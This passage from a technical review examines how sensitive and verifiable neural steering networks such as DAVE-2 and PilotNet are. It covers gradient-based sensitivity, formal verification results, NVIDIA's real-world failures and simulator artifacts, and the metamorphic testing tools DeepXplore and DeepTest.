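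Many natural changes fall between these extremes because they move pixels together but not in the most damaging pattern. If every pixel becomes brighter by $\varepsilon$, the output moves by $\varepsilon \sum g_i$, in which positive and negative gradients cancel. If all the gradients in the example had the same size and 60 percent were positive, the output would move by a fifth of the worst-case amount, about 0.06. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyzes the most harmful perturbations within $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $n$. To change a linear classifier's answer, such a perturbation has to be about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as large as the worst one possible in all $n$ directions. The same geometry applies to a steering output that is locally linear, so a perturbation limited to 1 percent of the directions has about a tenth of the worst-case effect for the same overall size, or 0.03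 in the example.

Sensitivity grows with image size, but more slowly than the 2014 argument implied. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that typical weights shrink as the number of inputs grows, so the worst-case effect increases with $\sqrt{n}$. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of values, which would make the network about twice as sensitive. They proved the $\sqrt{n}$ growth for most common architectures before training, including convolutional ones. In their experiments with image classifiers, the pattern persisted after training but faded when they penalized large gradients strongly enough.

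By the same reasoning, a single untrained neuron with 39,600 inputs and standard starting weights has a mean absolute gradient of about 0.004, so the 0.001 in the example is not extreme. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that long training could still improve accuracy on test images after the training error stopped falling, but it made the classifiers much more vulnerable. If steering networks behave the same way, a contest that rewards only low error may favor the more sensitive networks.

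### Where the linear picture breaks down

A network with ReLU activations is exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, because the same units are switched on throughout each region. The gradient is constant within a region and changes when a perturbation is large enough to switch a unit on or off.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated every point where the straight line from an image to its adversarial copy crosses from one linear region of the network to another. In their digit and object classifiers, the line passed through many regions, and the gradient along it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 percent on average. They concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples rests on a false assumption.

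Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that gradient size predicted the average damage to their classifiers very well. Both results can hold because individual gradients can change a great deal along the line while damage is still greater on average in networks with larger gradients. Neither team tested steering networks. The formula $\varepsilon \sum |g_i|$ is best used as an estimate of a network's sensitivity near an image, not as an upper limit, because the true worst case can be larger or smaller.

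The formula also ignores limits on the network's input and output. A black pixel can't get darker, and some steering networks end in a function such as tanh, which levels off near −1 and 1. The gradient at the clear image is a poor predictor of how fog or darkness will affect steering, because they change many pixels by far more than two brightness steps.

### Steering has no class boundary

A classifier's answer stays the same until a perturbation moves the image across the boundary between two categories. For a linear classifier that answers according to the sign of $w^\top x$, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation that reverses the answer. The required change per pixel is proportional to $|w^\top x|$, so an image farther from the boundary must be changed more before the answer reverses.

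A steering output has no margin within which small changes to the image leave it the same, so almost every perturbation moves it by some amount. Researchers therefore have to decide how much is too much, and an attack's success rate means little without that threshold. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack on a steering network as successful when the output changes by more than a threshold chosen in advance, and reports success rates for four thresholds.

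Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, treated steering as both a classification and a regression problem, using Udacity's images. For classification, they divided the labels into left, straight and right, with cut-offs at −0.15 and 0.15. (If the labels are in radians, 0.15 is 8.6 degrees at the steering wheel.) An attack that changes the prediction from 0.14 to 0.16 therefore counts as successful because it crosses a cut-off, while one that changes it from 0.2 to 1.0 doesn't count, although only the second would take the car off its path.

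For regression, Chernikova and colleagues compared each image's squared error before and after the attack. The largest increase was 69-fold, which is an 8.3-fold increase in the error itself. With that increase, a network that was wrong by a tenth of a degree would still be within one degree of the driver. The ratio tends to be largest for images on which the network was almost exactly right before the attack. The change in the output, measured in a unit such as degrees, is easier to relate to driving.

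### Why layer-by-layer bounds are too loose

Attacks show that an output can move at least a certain distance. To reassure anyone, a calculation has to show that it cannot move further. One candidate is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot \max_i |x_i - x'_i|$$

holds for every pair of images $x$ and $x'$. If no input value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the output cannot change by more than $L\varepsilon$, and this holds whether or not the network is close to linear. In the worked example, $L$ is at least 39,600 × 0.001 = 39.6, and it could be much higher because other images may have steeper gradients.

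Finding $L$ exactly is impractical for a network of DAVE-2's size. An upper bound is easy to calculate by multiplying together the most that each layer can enlarge a difference, but it is usually far too high. For example, if a tiny network's first layer makes two copies of its input and its second layer subtracts one copy from the other, the output is always zero. The layer-by-layer calculation doesn't account for the copies always changing together. It includes the case where one rises while the other falls, so its result is that the output could change by twice as much as the input.

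DAVE-2 has nine layers with weights, so if each layer's factor were twice as high as necessary, the final bound would be 2⁹ = 512 times too high. In the worked example, a true maximum of 0.31 would become a bound of about 159, on a scale only 2 units wide. Such a bound would be correct, but it would not show whether the network is safe. The Lipschitz constant also has to cover every possible image, including random static that no road camera would record.

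### Proofs about particular images

Formal verification gives the strongest theoretical evidence because it can prove a limit on the output for every image in a defined set. The set usually contains all images within a fixed distance of one recorded image, as *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues called for methods to verify DAVE-2's robustness, and formal verification is one such method.

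An exact proof has to cover both states of every ReLU unit that the perturbation could switch on or off. Counting each position in each feature map separately, DAVE-2 has 107,032 units before the output, so the number of combinations can be enormous. Most verifiers therefore replace the graph of each uncertain unit's ReLU function with a simpler shape that encloses it. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 1, the verifier may use a triangle that encloses the two straight parts of the graph. At an input of 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. The computed range of steering outputs always contains the true range but may be much wider, so a failed proof doesn't mean the network fails.

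Few proofs limit how far a change in the image can move the steering angle in networks modeled on DAVE-2. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the verifier Neurify and applied it to a smaller version of DAVE-2, with two convolutional layers instead of five and 10,276 ReLU units, about a tenth of the original number. The test used ten Udacity images. Neurify had an hour per case to prove that the steering angle would stay within 30 degrees of its original value, or to find a changed image for which it did not. The table gives the number of images with each outcome, with the size of the image changes measured in brightness steps.

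| Allowed change | Limit proved | Limit broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately, up to 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each pixel separately, up to 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Each pixel separately, up to 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Each pixel separately, up to 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All pixels together, up to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All pixels together, up to 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All pixels together, up to 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

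The two rows for changes of up to 10 steps confirm the gradient argument on a real steering network. Neurify found changes that moved the output by more than 30 degrees for all ten images when every pixel could change separately, but proved that the output stayed within 30 degrees for all ten when the pixels had to change together. A 30-degree limit still allows large errors. If it refers to the steering wheel, and the car has the dimensions assumed earlier, an error of 30 degrees held for one second at 15 meters per second moves the car 1.4 meters sideways.

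The same verifier, Neurify, failed on a larger network. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) describes an attempt to prove a tighter limit of 10 degrees, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 2 steps, for a DAVE-2 variant with over 80,000 neurons that Pei and colleagues had trained. Neurify ran for an average of 5.6 hours per case without proving or disproving any of the ten. The researchers then removed five layers and trained the smaller network to imitate the original. Neurify proved all ten cases for the smaller network in about 41 minutes each, but these proofs do not apply to the original.

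A network can also become easier to verify by responding less to the road. At the extreme, a network that always outputs "straight" is completely insensitive to the image and useless for driving. For another verifier, the same researchers removed all the convolutional layers, and every proof then took less than a minute. But the new network's outputs differed from the original's by an RMSE of 0.25 (an MSE of 0.062). On Udacity's test set, always predicting "straight" gives an RMSE of 0.21. The two figures come from different comparisons, but they suggest that the new network may have lost most of its ability to steer. Other reduced versions had much smaller errors.

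Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, were the first to compute useful bounds for the full-size network. Their network has 107,032 units, the number implied by DAVE-2's published layer sizes. Their method bounds small groups of units together, which preserves some of the dependencies that layer-by-layer bounds lose. They trained the network on adversarial images and tested it on about 100 frames from a Udacity recording. Its mean absolute error was 7.37 degrees on unchanged images. With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, they proved that the mean error could not exceed 10.17 degrees, which took about two minutes per image. With changes of up to 2/255, the guaranteed range of outputs was 16.54 degrees wide on average.

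This is progress, but a range that wide doesn't guarantee that a car will stay in its lane. If the angles are at the steering wheel and the output can move 8.3 degrees to either side, an error of that size would carry a car traveling at 25 meters per second about a meter sideways in one second. The true range may be narrower than the proven one. The network was also not very accurate to begin with. Komanda, the winner of Udacity's contest, had an RMSE of about 2.9 degrees on other images, so its mean absolute error on them was no higher than that.

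### From a bound on the output to a car in its lane

Limits on each pixel are convenient for proofs but don't correspond to weather. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, note that a set large enough to contain a night-time version of an image also contains pictures that no camera could take. They used the driving simulator CARLA to render the same view in clear conditions and in fog, at night or with a low sun. Their verifier then covered every blend of the two images:

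$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The strength $s$ is now the only unknown for each view, so the bounds can be much tighter. The team verified four steering networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units, two for a highway and two for an urban road with tighter corners. For each road, one network was trained only on clear images and the other on all four conditions.

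To relate steering to lane keeping, Ghalan and colleagues used the same approximation as the earlier drift estimates, in which a constant steering error moves the car sideways in proportion to the square of the distance driven. Their simulated car drove at 20 mph (8.9 meters per second) with 67 centimeters to spare on each side. They assumed that an error lasts 1.85 seconds, which gives a tolerance of 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. The verifier compared this tolerance with the average steering change along the route, because brief errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 60 mph it would be 0.09 degrees if everything else stayed the same.

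The verifier's result matched the simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases, excluding the clear-weather cases, where the steering change is zero by definition. All six highway cases matched, but the team had chosen the 1.85 seconds using highway drives. The two mismatches were on the urban road, where the network trained on all conditions drove safely in fog and at night, but the verifier certified it for neither. The verifier allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to change from one view to the next in the most harmful way, which did not happen in any simulated drive.

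Some of the matches are also less convincing than they look. For the network trained only on clear images, full-strength fog on the urban road shifted the average steering by 0.69 of the tolerance, and a low sun by 0.37. By Ghalan and colleagues' criterion, the car should have stayed in its lane in both conditions, but it left the lane on every lap. An average over the whole route can hide a large error in one bend, which may be what happened. The largest shifts came at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance for fog and 1.87 times for a low sun. Ghalan and colleagues present these as failures that a check at full strength would have missed, but they have not yet driven the car at those strengths.

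A proof also can't establish that its set of images represents real conditions; finding out which perturbations occur on roads, and how often, requires observation. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but the network's output changed far more with the formula's fog than with CARLA's. Their blends of clear and dense-fog images are also imperfect, because they don't exactly reproduce the way thin fog hides distant objects more than near ones. They left out rain because CARLA varies it randomly over time.

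Even a perfect bound on the network's output for a fixed set of views would not show whether the car stays in its lane. A steering error moves the car, so the camera then records the road from a new position, where the bound doesn't apply.

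## What NVIDIA's engineers saw in their own cars

The engineers who built DAVE and PilotNet watched their networks steer real vehicles for years and reported several failures that followed changes in the image. These reports deserve weight because the failures happened in working systems and a developer gains little from publicizing them. But each report covers a single case and gives few numbers, and the engineers chose which cases to describe.

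### Sunlight, fences and banners

In the earliest case, LeCun and colleagues reported that the small truck DAVE seemed to drive toward the sun whenever the sun was low on the horizon. They wrote that it "occasionally" made wrong decisions in this situation, while Bojarski and colleagues wrote "frequently" in their 2020 account. The team recorded all the training data in winter, when the sun was very low, so a lack of low sun in the data does not explain the failure. The cameras' automatic exposure probably contributed, because the images became very dark when the truck drove into sunlight, which made obstacles hard to detect. Neither account explains why the truck turned toward the sun instead of away from it.

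A similar failure nearly spoiled a public demonstration of PilotNet at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2017. Just before Christmas, during an unusual spell of rain, NVIDIA's team set up a closed course with paved, gravel and grass surfaces and movable construction obstacles. They tuned the car with training data recorded there. When the sun came out, the car drove worse. Then the fences and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. The engineers quickly retrained the network with recordings that included different light and different objects around the track. The car then drove well throughout the show, carrying hundreds of passengers.

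The network had probably learned to steer partly by the fences and banners, which would explain why it failed after someone moved them. But the 2020 account gives no failure rate, and the light had changed before the fences were moved, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The retraining shows only that the network could learn the new conditions on that course.

The engineers also noticed that PilotNet's predicted path sometimes jumped back and forth from one frame to the next, although neighboring frames are nearly identical. They traced the jumps to mislabeled training examples, and the path became steadier after they removed those examples. The car had driven reasonably well even before then, because it responds too slowly to follow such rapid changes. A car can therefore drive acceptably even when its network's output is sensitive to small differences between images.

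### What the saliency maps showed

To find out which parts of the image the network was using, NVIDIA's team made saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most influence the output. *VisualBackProp* (2016) introduced their method, which needs less computation than the steering network and so can run in the car. The software first averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one. It enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the previous layer's and multiplies the two position by position. It then repeats this, layer by layer, down to the input image, so a spot stays bright only if it is active in every layer.

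The saliency maps that Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2017 looked reassuring. They highlighted lane lines, the lower parts of parked cars and the grass at the edge of an unmarked road, but not the lines of a crosswalk. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the team knew, had never appeared in the training data.

The team checked the maps on 200 images. When they shifted only the highlighted regions sideways, the steering output changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. However, they had first widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels in every direction, which turns one highlighted pixel into a patch of up to 61 by 61 pixels in an input 66 pixels high. The widened regions therefore probably covered much of the picture, including many things the map had left dark.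 The published curves also show the median change, so the background could have mattered a lot in some images.

The method is also limited because it uses only the output of the convolutional layers and ignores how the fully connected layers turn that output into a steering command. If an engineer set all the weights in the final layer to zero, the network would output the same number for every image, but its saliency maps would not change.

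A map also shows where in the image the network is active, but not which property of that region matters. If a network responded to a faint distortion in a lamppost, the map would highlight the lamppost, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the network uses lampposts to find the edge of the road.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that this risk is real. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. They then tested several explanation methods, but not NVIDIA's. The saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, sometimes even if the classifier did not use it, and they did not reliably show when a classifier relied on the blur. In a study with 200 participants, none of the methods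 led participants to clearly reject the faulty classifiers unless the participants knew which cue to look for.

Influence maps can still help when the cue is visible and the engineer knows what it is. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) describes a steering network trained to read its command from the brightness of a small patch in the image instead of from the road. The researchers used this network to confirm that their comparison of influence maps could detect this. They had planted the patch themselves, whereas NVIDIA's engineers had to discover an accidental cue.

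### High scores for the wrong reason

Until 2019, networks that did well in NVIDIA's simulator also did well on the road. Then the team added training data, adjusted the network's design, and changed how it sampled the data. The distance between failures in simulation kept rising, but driving on the road became less stable.

The first clue came when someone accidentally included recordings of lane changes in the simulator tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane performed these lane changes perfectly, although nothing in the view of the road indicated that they should. The only reason to move over was that the human driver had done so in the recording, which the networks should have had no way to detect.

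It could detect it because of the flat-ground assumption that the simulator uses when it shifts a recorded view to the simulated car's position. To imitate a camera that has moved sideways by a distance $d$, the software has to move a pixel $y$ rows below the horizon by

$$\Delta x = \frac{d}{h}\,y$$

pixels, where $h$ is the camera's height above the road. Pixels above the horizon stay where they are. But all parts of an upright lamppost are about equally far away, so they should all move by the same amount. Instead, the software moves the base of the post the most and the part above the horizon not at all, so the lower part leans.

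The tangent of the lean is $d/h$, where $d$ is the shift and $h$ is the camera's height, whether the post is near or far. With a camera 1.5 meters above the road, a shift of half a meter tilts every post by 18 degrees. The lean therefore indicates the size and direction of the shift. It disappears when the simulated car returns to the human driver's path, so a network that steers to reduce the distortion will follow that path, even if it leads into another lane.

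The networks had learned to do this because NVIDIA trained them on the same kind of shifted images. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues had written that the distortions "don't pose a big problem for network training". In 2019, the team found the same behavior with synthetic images of a completely flat world, where there are no posts to lean, and concluded that networks can also use pixel-level effects that people cannot see. The team did not identify these effects. One possibility is slight blurring, which can occur when software calculates the pixels of a shifted image from their neighbors.

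The training labels made the problem worse, because at the time they came from the path the human driver took. If the driver is 20 centimeters left of the lane center, a typical deviation according to the 2020 account, and the software leaves the image unaltered, the label continues along the driver's path. If the software takes an image from a centered car and shifts the viewpoint 20 centimeters to the left, the label leads back to the center. Both images show the road from the same position, so only the artifacts indicate which label is right. Real roads have no such artifacts, so a network trained this way may treat an off-center position as normal and correct it too little.

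The simulator could not expose this weakness, because its images contained the same artifacts. By choosing the networks with the best simulator scores, the engineers unintentionally selected those that relied most on artifacts. They called this behavior cheating, although the training had rewarded it.

### Measuring the effect and removing it

To separate the two cues, the team had a driver cover the same route on the Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. The engineers then ran the network in the simulator on each recording. It should take the same path through the lane both times if it steers by the road, but drift toward whichever side the human drove on if it follows the artifacts.

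They named the effect "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA, and scored it as

$$\text{MAPA} = \frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L - \bar{y}}{y_{HL}} + \frac{y_R - \bar{y}}{y_{HR}}\right| \times 100\%$$

Here $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the network's average distances from the lane center on the left-biased and right-biased recordings, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the two. The human driver's average distances are $y_{HL}$ and $y_{HR}$. Distances to the left are positive. In NVIDIA's example, the human drives one meter to the left and then one meter to the right, and the network ends up half a meter to the same side each time. The mean $\bar{y}$ is zero, so the score is

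$$\frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{-0.5}{-1}\right| \times 100\% = 50\%$$

When the human's two distances are equal, as they are here, the score is the gap between the network's two paths divided by the gap between the human's two paths, or one meter divided by two meters. A network that always drives 30 centimeters too far left scores zero, because its position doesn't depend on the recording. A low score therefore rules out that dependence but does not show that the network drives well.

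Networks trained on human paths and tuned for the simulator often scored above 50 percent. After the team replaced the human path with the center of the lane, which people had marked by hand in the recordings, scores fell below 5 percent. Both images in the earlier example now have the same label, which is to steer 20 centimeters back to the right. The network can get that label from the road alone, while the artifacts show only the software's part of the offset and not the driver's.

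Even with the new labels, the artifacts remain a useful clue to the total offset. If the software's shifts are typically twice as large as the drivers' own deviations, as they were in 2016, and independent of them, the shifts account for 80 percent of the variance in that offset. The team also began choosing the starting camera for each shifted view at random, so that the same final position comes with different distortions.

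Bojarski and colleagues write that the retrained networks drove excellently on the road, but they give no road figures from before and after the change and do not report how many networks they scored. The drop from above 50 percent to below 5 percent is large enough to make the explanation convincing. Part of the rise in PilotNet's simulated distance between failures before the fix may therefore have come from artifacts.

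Developers at comma.ai, whose driver-assistance software openpilot works in many production cars, ran into the same problem. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that estimates the distance to each point instead of assuming flat ground. Its errors still grow with the size of the shift, and the steering network learned to use them. To counter this, the developers added noise during training to limit the information extracted from each image to about 700 bits, which leaves less room for faint artifacts. The paper does not report how well the network drove without this limit, so it is unknown how much the limit helped.

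### Learning the wrong cause

NVIDIA's case is an example of a wider problem in imitation learning. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input image includes the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but it fails to brake on the road because the light comes on only when the car is already braking. Removing the dashboard from the image improves the driving, even though the recorded data then contain less information.

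They also cite an experiment in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the network learns to repeat the previous action.

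More data can make such errors worse. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks that received the car's speed along with the image. A stopped car in the recordings usually stays stopped, so the networks learned to link low speed with not accelerating, and some simulated cars stopped and never moved again. The share of drives that failed this way rose as the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours.

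Researchers disagree about the cause. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, blame feedback from the network's own errors, as in the drift that Pomerleau described. They argue that the networks in these experiments received all the relevant information, so enough data covering every situation would have taught them the right rule. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) shows that feedback can't be the whole explanation. In its example task, the imitator makes only one decision, so errors can't build up, but it still learns the wrong rule because it lacks information the expert had.

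Feedback does not explain NVIDIA's case well either, because the artifacts were absent on the road from the first frame, before the network had made any error. The engineers had to change the labels. More recordings with the same labels would not have helped, because the artifacts would still have been the best guide to the right answer. Other cases have needed different remedies, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that no fix for one case has yet been shown to work for another.

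## Tests on recorded images with changed light, weather and camera position

NVIDIA's engineers discovered mostly by accident which changes disrupted their networks' steering, such as the sun coming out or someone moving a banner. Researchers can search for such weaknesses deliberately with a trained network and a recorded drive. They darken a frame or add fog to it, run the network on both versions and compare the outputs. This test is fast and needs no car. DeepXplore, a tool that Pei and colleagues built in 2017, found about one failure per second on a laptop.

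It is hard to decide when the network's steering output for a changed image is wrong. The steering label belongs to the original image, and nobody drove past the same spot, in the same position, in fog to record another. Jahangirova (2021) notes that developers can score traffic sign recognition with standard accuracy measures but have no equally detailed measures for steering. Even a person labeling the foggy image by hand could not give a single right answer, because slightly different steering angles can all be safe.

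Researchers have used two methods to find steering errors without knowing the correct angle for each image. One is to run several networks on the same image. If two steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is wrong. The other is to use a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with the sine function. Since sin(−x) = −sin(x), a tester can catch a faulty sine program by comparing its outputs for x and −x, without knowing the correct value of either. For a steering network, adding fog to the image should leave the angle unchanged, and mirroring the image should reverse its sign.

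### DeepXplore compares three networks

Pei and colleagues applied DeepXplore to the three DAVE-2 variants they had trained on Udacity's images. It starts from an unlabeled image on which the networks agree and picks one network, $j$, at random. It then changes the image step by step, following the gradient, to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

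Here $c$ is the category that all the networks assigned to the original image, and $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence in it. The first two terms push network $j$ to predict a category other than $c$ while keeping the other networks' predictions at $c$. The last term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron that no test image has activated so far, and raising it is meant to make the test images more varied. In the driving tests, $\lambda_1$ was 1 and $\lambda_2$ was 0.1. The search stops as soon as the networks disagree.

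The formula suits classifiers, which made up twelve of the fifteen networks in the study. A steering network outputs an angle instead of a category, so the natural equivalent is to push one network's angle away from the others'. Two continuous outputs are almost never exactly equal, so counting disagreements requires a minimum gap, which the paper does not give. Minimum gaps of one degree and twenty degrees would produce very different counts from the same networks.

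To keep the images realistic, Pei and colleagues restricted the changes in three ways:

- For lighting, every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, and the average gradient decides which.
- For a partly covered camera, the search may change pixels only inside one small rectangle, which it can place anywhere.
- For dirt on the lens, it may only darken pixels, in many tiny patches.

The published counts for driving cover only lighting changes. Starting from 2,000 randomly chosen images for each network, DeepXplore found 1,720 disagreements for DAVE-orig (86 percent), 1,866 for DAVE-norminit (93 percent) and 1,930 for DAVE-dropout (97 percent).

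These rates may be less alarming than they look. Changing all pixels together is a mild kind of perturbation, but the search could take many steps, each of which changed the brightness by 10, and the paper does not report how dark or bright the images had become when the networks disagreed. In the best-known example, one variant steers left on the original picture and right on a copy that Pei and colleagues describe as slightly darker, where, in their words, it "crashes into the guardrail". The test did not involve driving a car, and the crash is their interpretation of a steering angle computed for one picture.

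The counts also depend on which networks are compared, and a low count may mean only that the networks are alike. In a separate experiment, Pei and colleagues varied how much two digit classifiers differed. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. When they differed by 100 images it took 616, and when they differed by one image it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

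The method misses any mistake that all the networks make in the same way. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. That argument is weak for these three networks, which share a basic design and training images. If Udacity's drives contained no fog, all three would probably handle fog badly, and perhaps in the same way.

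### DeepTest uses a relation with a tolerance

A metamorphic relation makes it possible to test one network on its own. Tian and colleagues built DeepTest on this principle and applied it to the Udacity entries Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. They altered recorded images in seven simple ways:

- shifting the image by 10 to 100 pixels both sideways and vertically
- enlarging it 1.5 to 6 times
- shearing it
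- rotating it by 3 to 30 degrees
- multiplying the contrast by 1.2 to 3
- adding 10 to 100 brightness steps
- blurring it with one of four filters

DeepTest also added fog and rain to the images with Photoshop effects. Its search combined random pairs of the simple changes and kept the images that activated neurons that earlier images had not.

Requiring exactly the same steering for the altered image would flag countless harmless differences. Tian and colleagues therefore accept an output if

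$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's steering for image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's output for the altered copy, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. The tester chooses $\lambda$.

Suppose the driver steered 0.10 radians and Chauffeur outputs 0.30 for a rainy copy of the image. The squared error is 0.04. Chauffeur's "MSE" of 0.06 is really an RMSE, as the contest scores already suggested. The code Tian and colleagues released, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, supports this, because it takes the square root and prints the result as "mse". The true MSE is therefore 0.06² = 0.0036, and with $\lambda = 5$ the limit is 0.018. The squared error exceeds this limit, so the rainy image breaks the relation.

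If the team put 0.06 itself into the formula, the limit was 0.30 and the same output passes. The smaller limit allows an error of 7.7 degrees at the steering wheel, and the larger one allows 31 degrees. With the car dimensions assumed earlier, holding these errors for one second at 15 meters per second moves the car sideways by 36 centimeters and 1.5 meters, respectively. The paper does not show which value the team used, so readers cannot tell how serious a "violation" is.

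Another problem is that the relation compares the network's output for the altered image with the human driver's steering, not with the network's output for the original image. A network that was already wrong on the original can therefore break the rule without changing its output. If a network's errors followed a bell curve, 2.5 percent of unaltered images would exceed the limit at $\lambda = 5$, or about 140 of the 5,614 images in Udacity's test set for each network. Tian and colleagues do not report how many unaltered images actually exceed it.

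Their reported errors count against it as the main explanation. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the altered images that broke the relation and 0.035 on their originals. Choosing images by their large errors guarantees some gap, but if the alterations had made no difference, the originals would have had equally large errors.

The relation also assumes that the right steering stays the same, which is reasonable for fog but not for a picture rotated by 30 degrees. To deal with this, Tian and colleagues added a filter. They kept a simple change, at a given strength, only if

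$$|\text{MSE}_{\text{(trans, param)}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}| \le \varepsilon$$

so that the network's average error on all images altered in this way stayed close to its error on the originals. A large increase, they reasoned, suggests that the correct steering has changed. It could equally mean that the network can't cope. If brightening by 100 steps ruined the output on every image, the filter would remove that test and the violations would disappear from the count.

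The filter also does not determine the correct steering angle for a slightly shifted image. A network trained like DAVE-2 to steer back when the view shifts sideways should change its output for such an image. DeepTest's relation can count that change as a fault, and one of the team's own examples of a false alarm is an image shifted by 50 pixels.

### What the 6,339 violations consist of

With $\lambda = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, DeepTest reported 6,339 violations for the three networks together. The table shows how the number depends on $\lambda$. Tian and colleagues applied the filter only to the simple changes, so $\varepsilon$ has no effect on the other columns.

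| λ | Simple changes (ε = 0.03) | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Because $\lambda$ multiplies a squared error, raising it from 1 to 10 widens the tolerance on the steering angle by a factor of only 3.2, yet this reduces the violations for simple changes from 23,391 to 3. At $\lambda = 5$, loosening the filter $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the count for simple changes from 95 to 641. Whether the tests find "thousands of erroneous behaviors" therefore depends largely on the threshold the testers chose.

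How much each column shrinks as the tolerance increases is more informative than any single count. Nearly all the violations for simple changes disappear with a modest increase, so they were small errors. Almost a third of the fog violations remain, which shows that fog had more than a marginal effect on the networks. More than half of the violations from the guided search also remain.

Rambo accounts for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog violations at $\lambda = 5$, and those 4,112 make up 65 percent of violations of all kinds. Chauffeur had 201 in fog and Epoch 135. In rain, Chauffeur had the most with 650, followed by Epoch with 64 and Rambo with 27. A network's weakness in one kind of bad weather is evidently a poor predictor of its weakness in another.

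Rambo's trouble with fog may come from its input, which consists of differences between successive frames. If the same haze covers every frame, it reduces the contrast of those differences. If a foggy frame follows a clear one, the difference image contains the fog itself, a change that would not occur between successive frames on a real drive. The paper does not describe how the team presented the frames, so Rambo's 4,112 violations could reflect a weakness of the network or a flaw in the test.

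Chauffeur had 97 of the 144 brightness violations, which is also odd because its software should undo most uniform brightening. The software, which ARiSE-Lab's code reproduces, spreads each image's brightness values over the whole available range before the network receives them. One likely reason for the violations is that adding up to 100 steps of brightness turns bright areas completely white, and no later adjustment can restore the lost detail.

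Tian and colleagues looked through the reported violations and judged 130 of them, about 2 percent, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe. Ninety of these came from Rambo. They call this check "subjective and approximate", and they had built the tool themselves. The check also covers only the images that DeepTest flagged, so it gives no estimate of how many unsafe outputs the tool missed.

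Even correctly flagged violations are not separate faults, because neighboring frames are nearly identical. If Rambo's 4,112 fog images are all different frames from one camera, they amount to less than three and a half minutes of video. Pei and colleagues had warned in the DeepXplore paper that the number of failures is a poor measure of a set of tests, because anyone can multiply a single failure by making tiny changes to the image.

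### DeepRoad generates snow and rain

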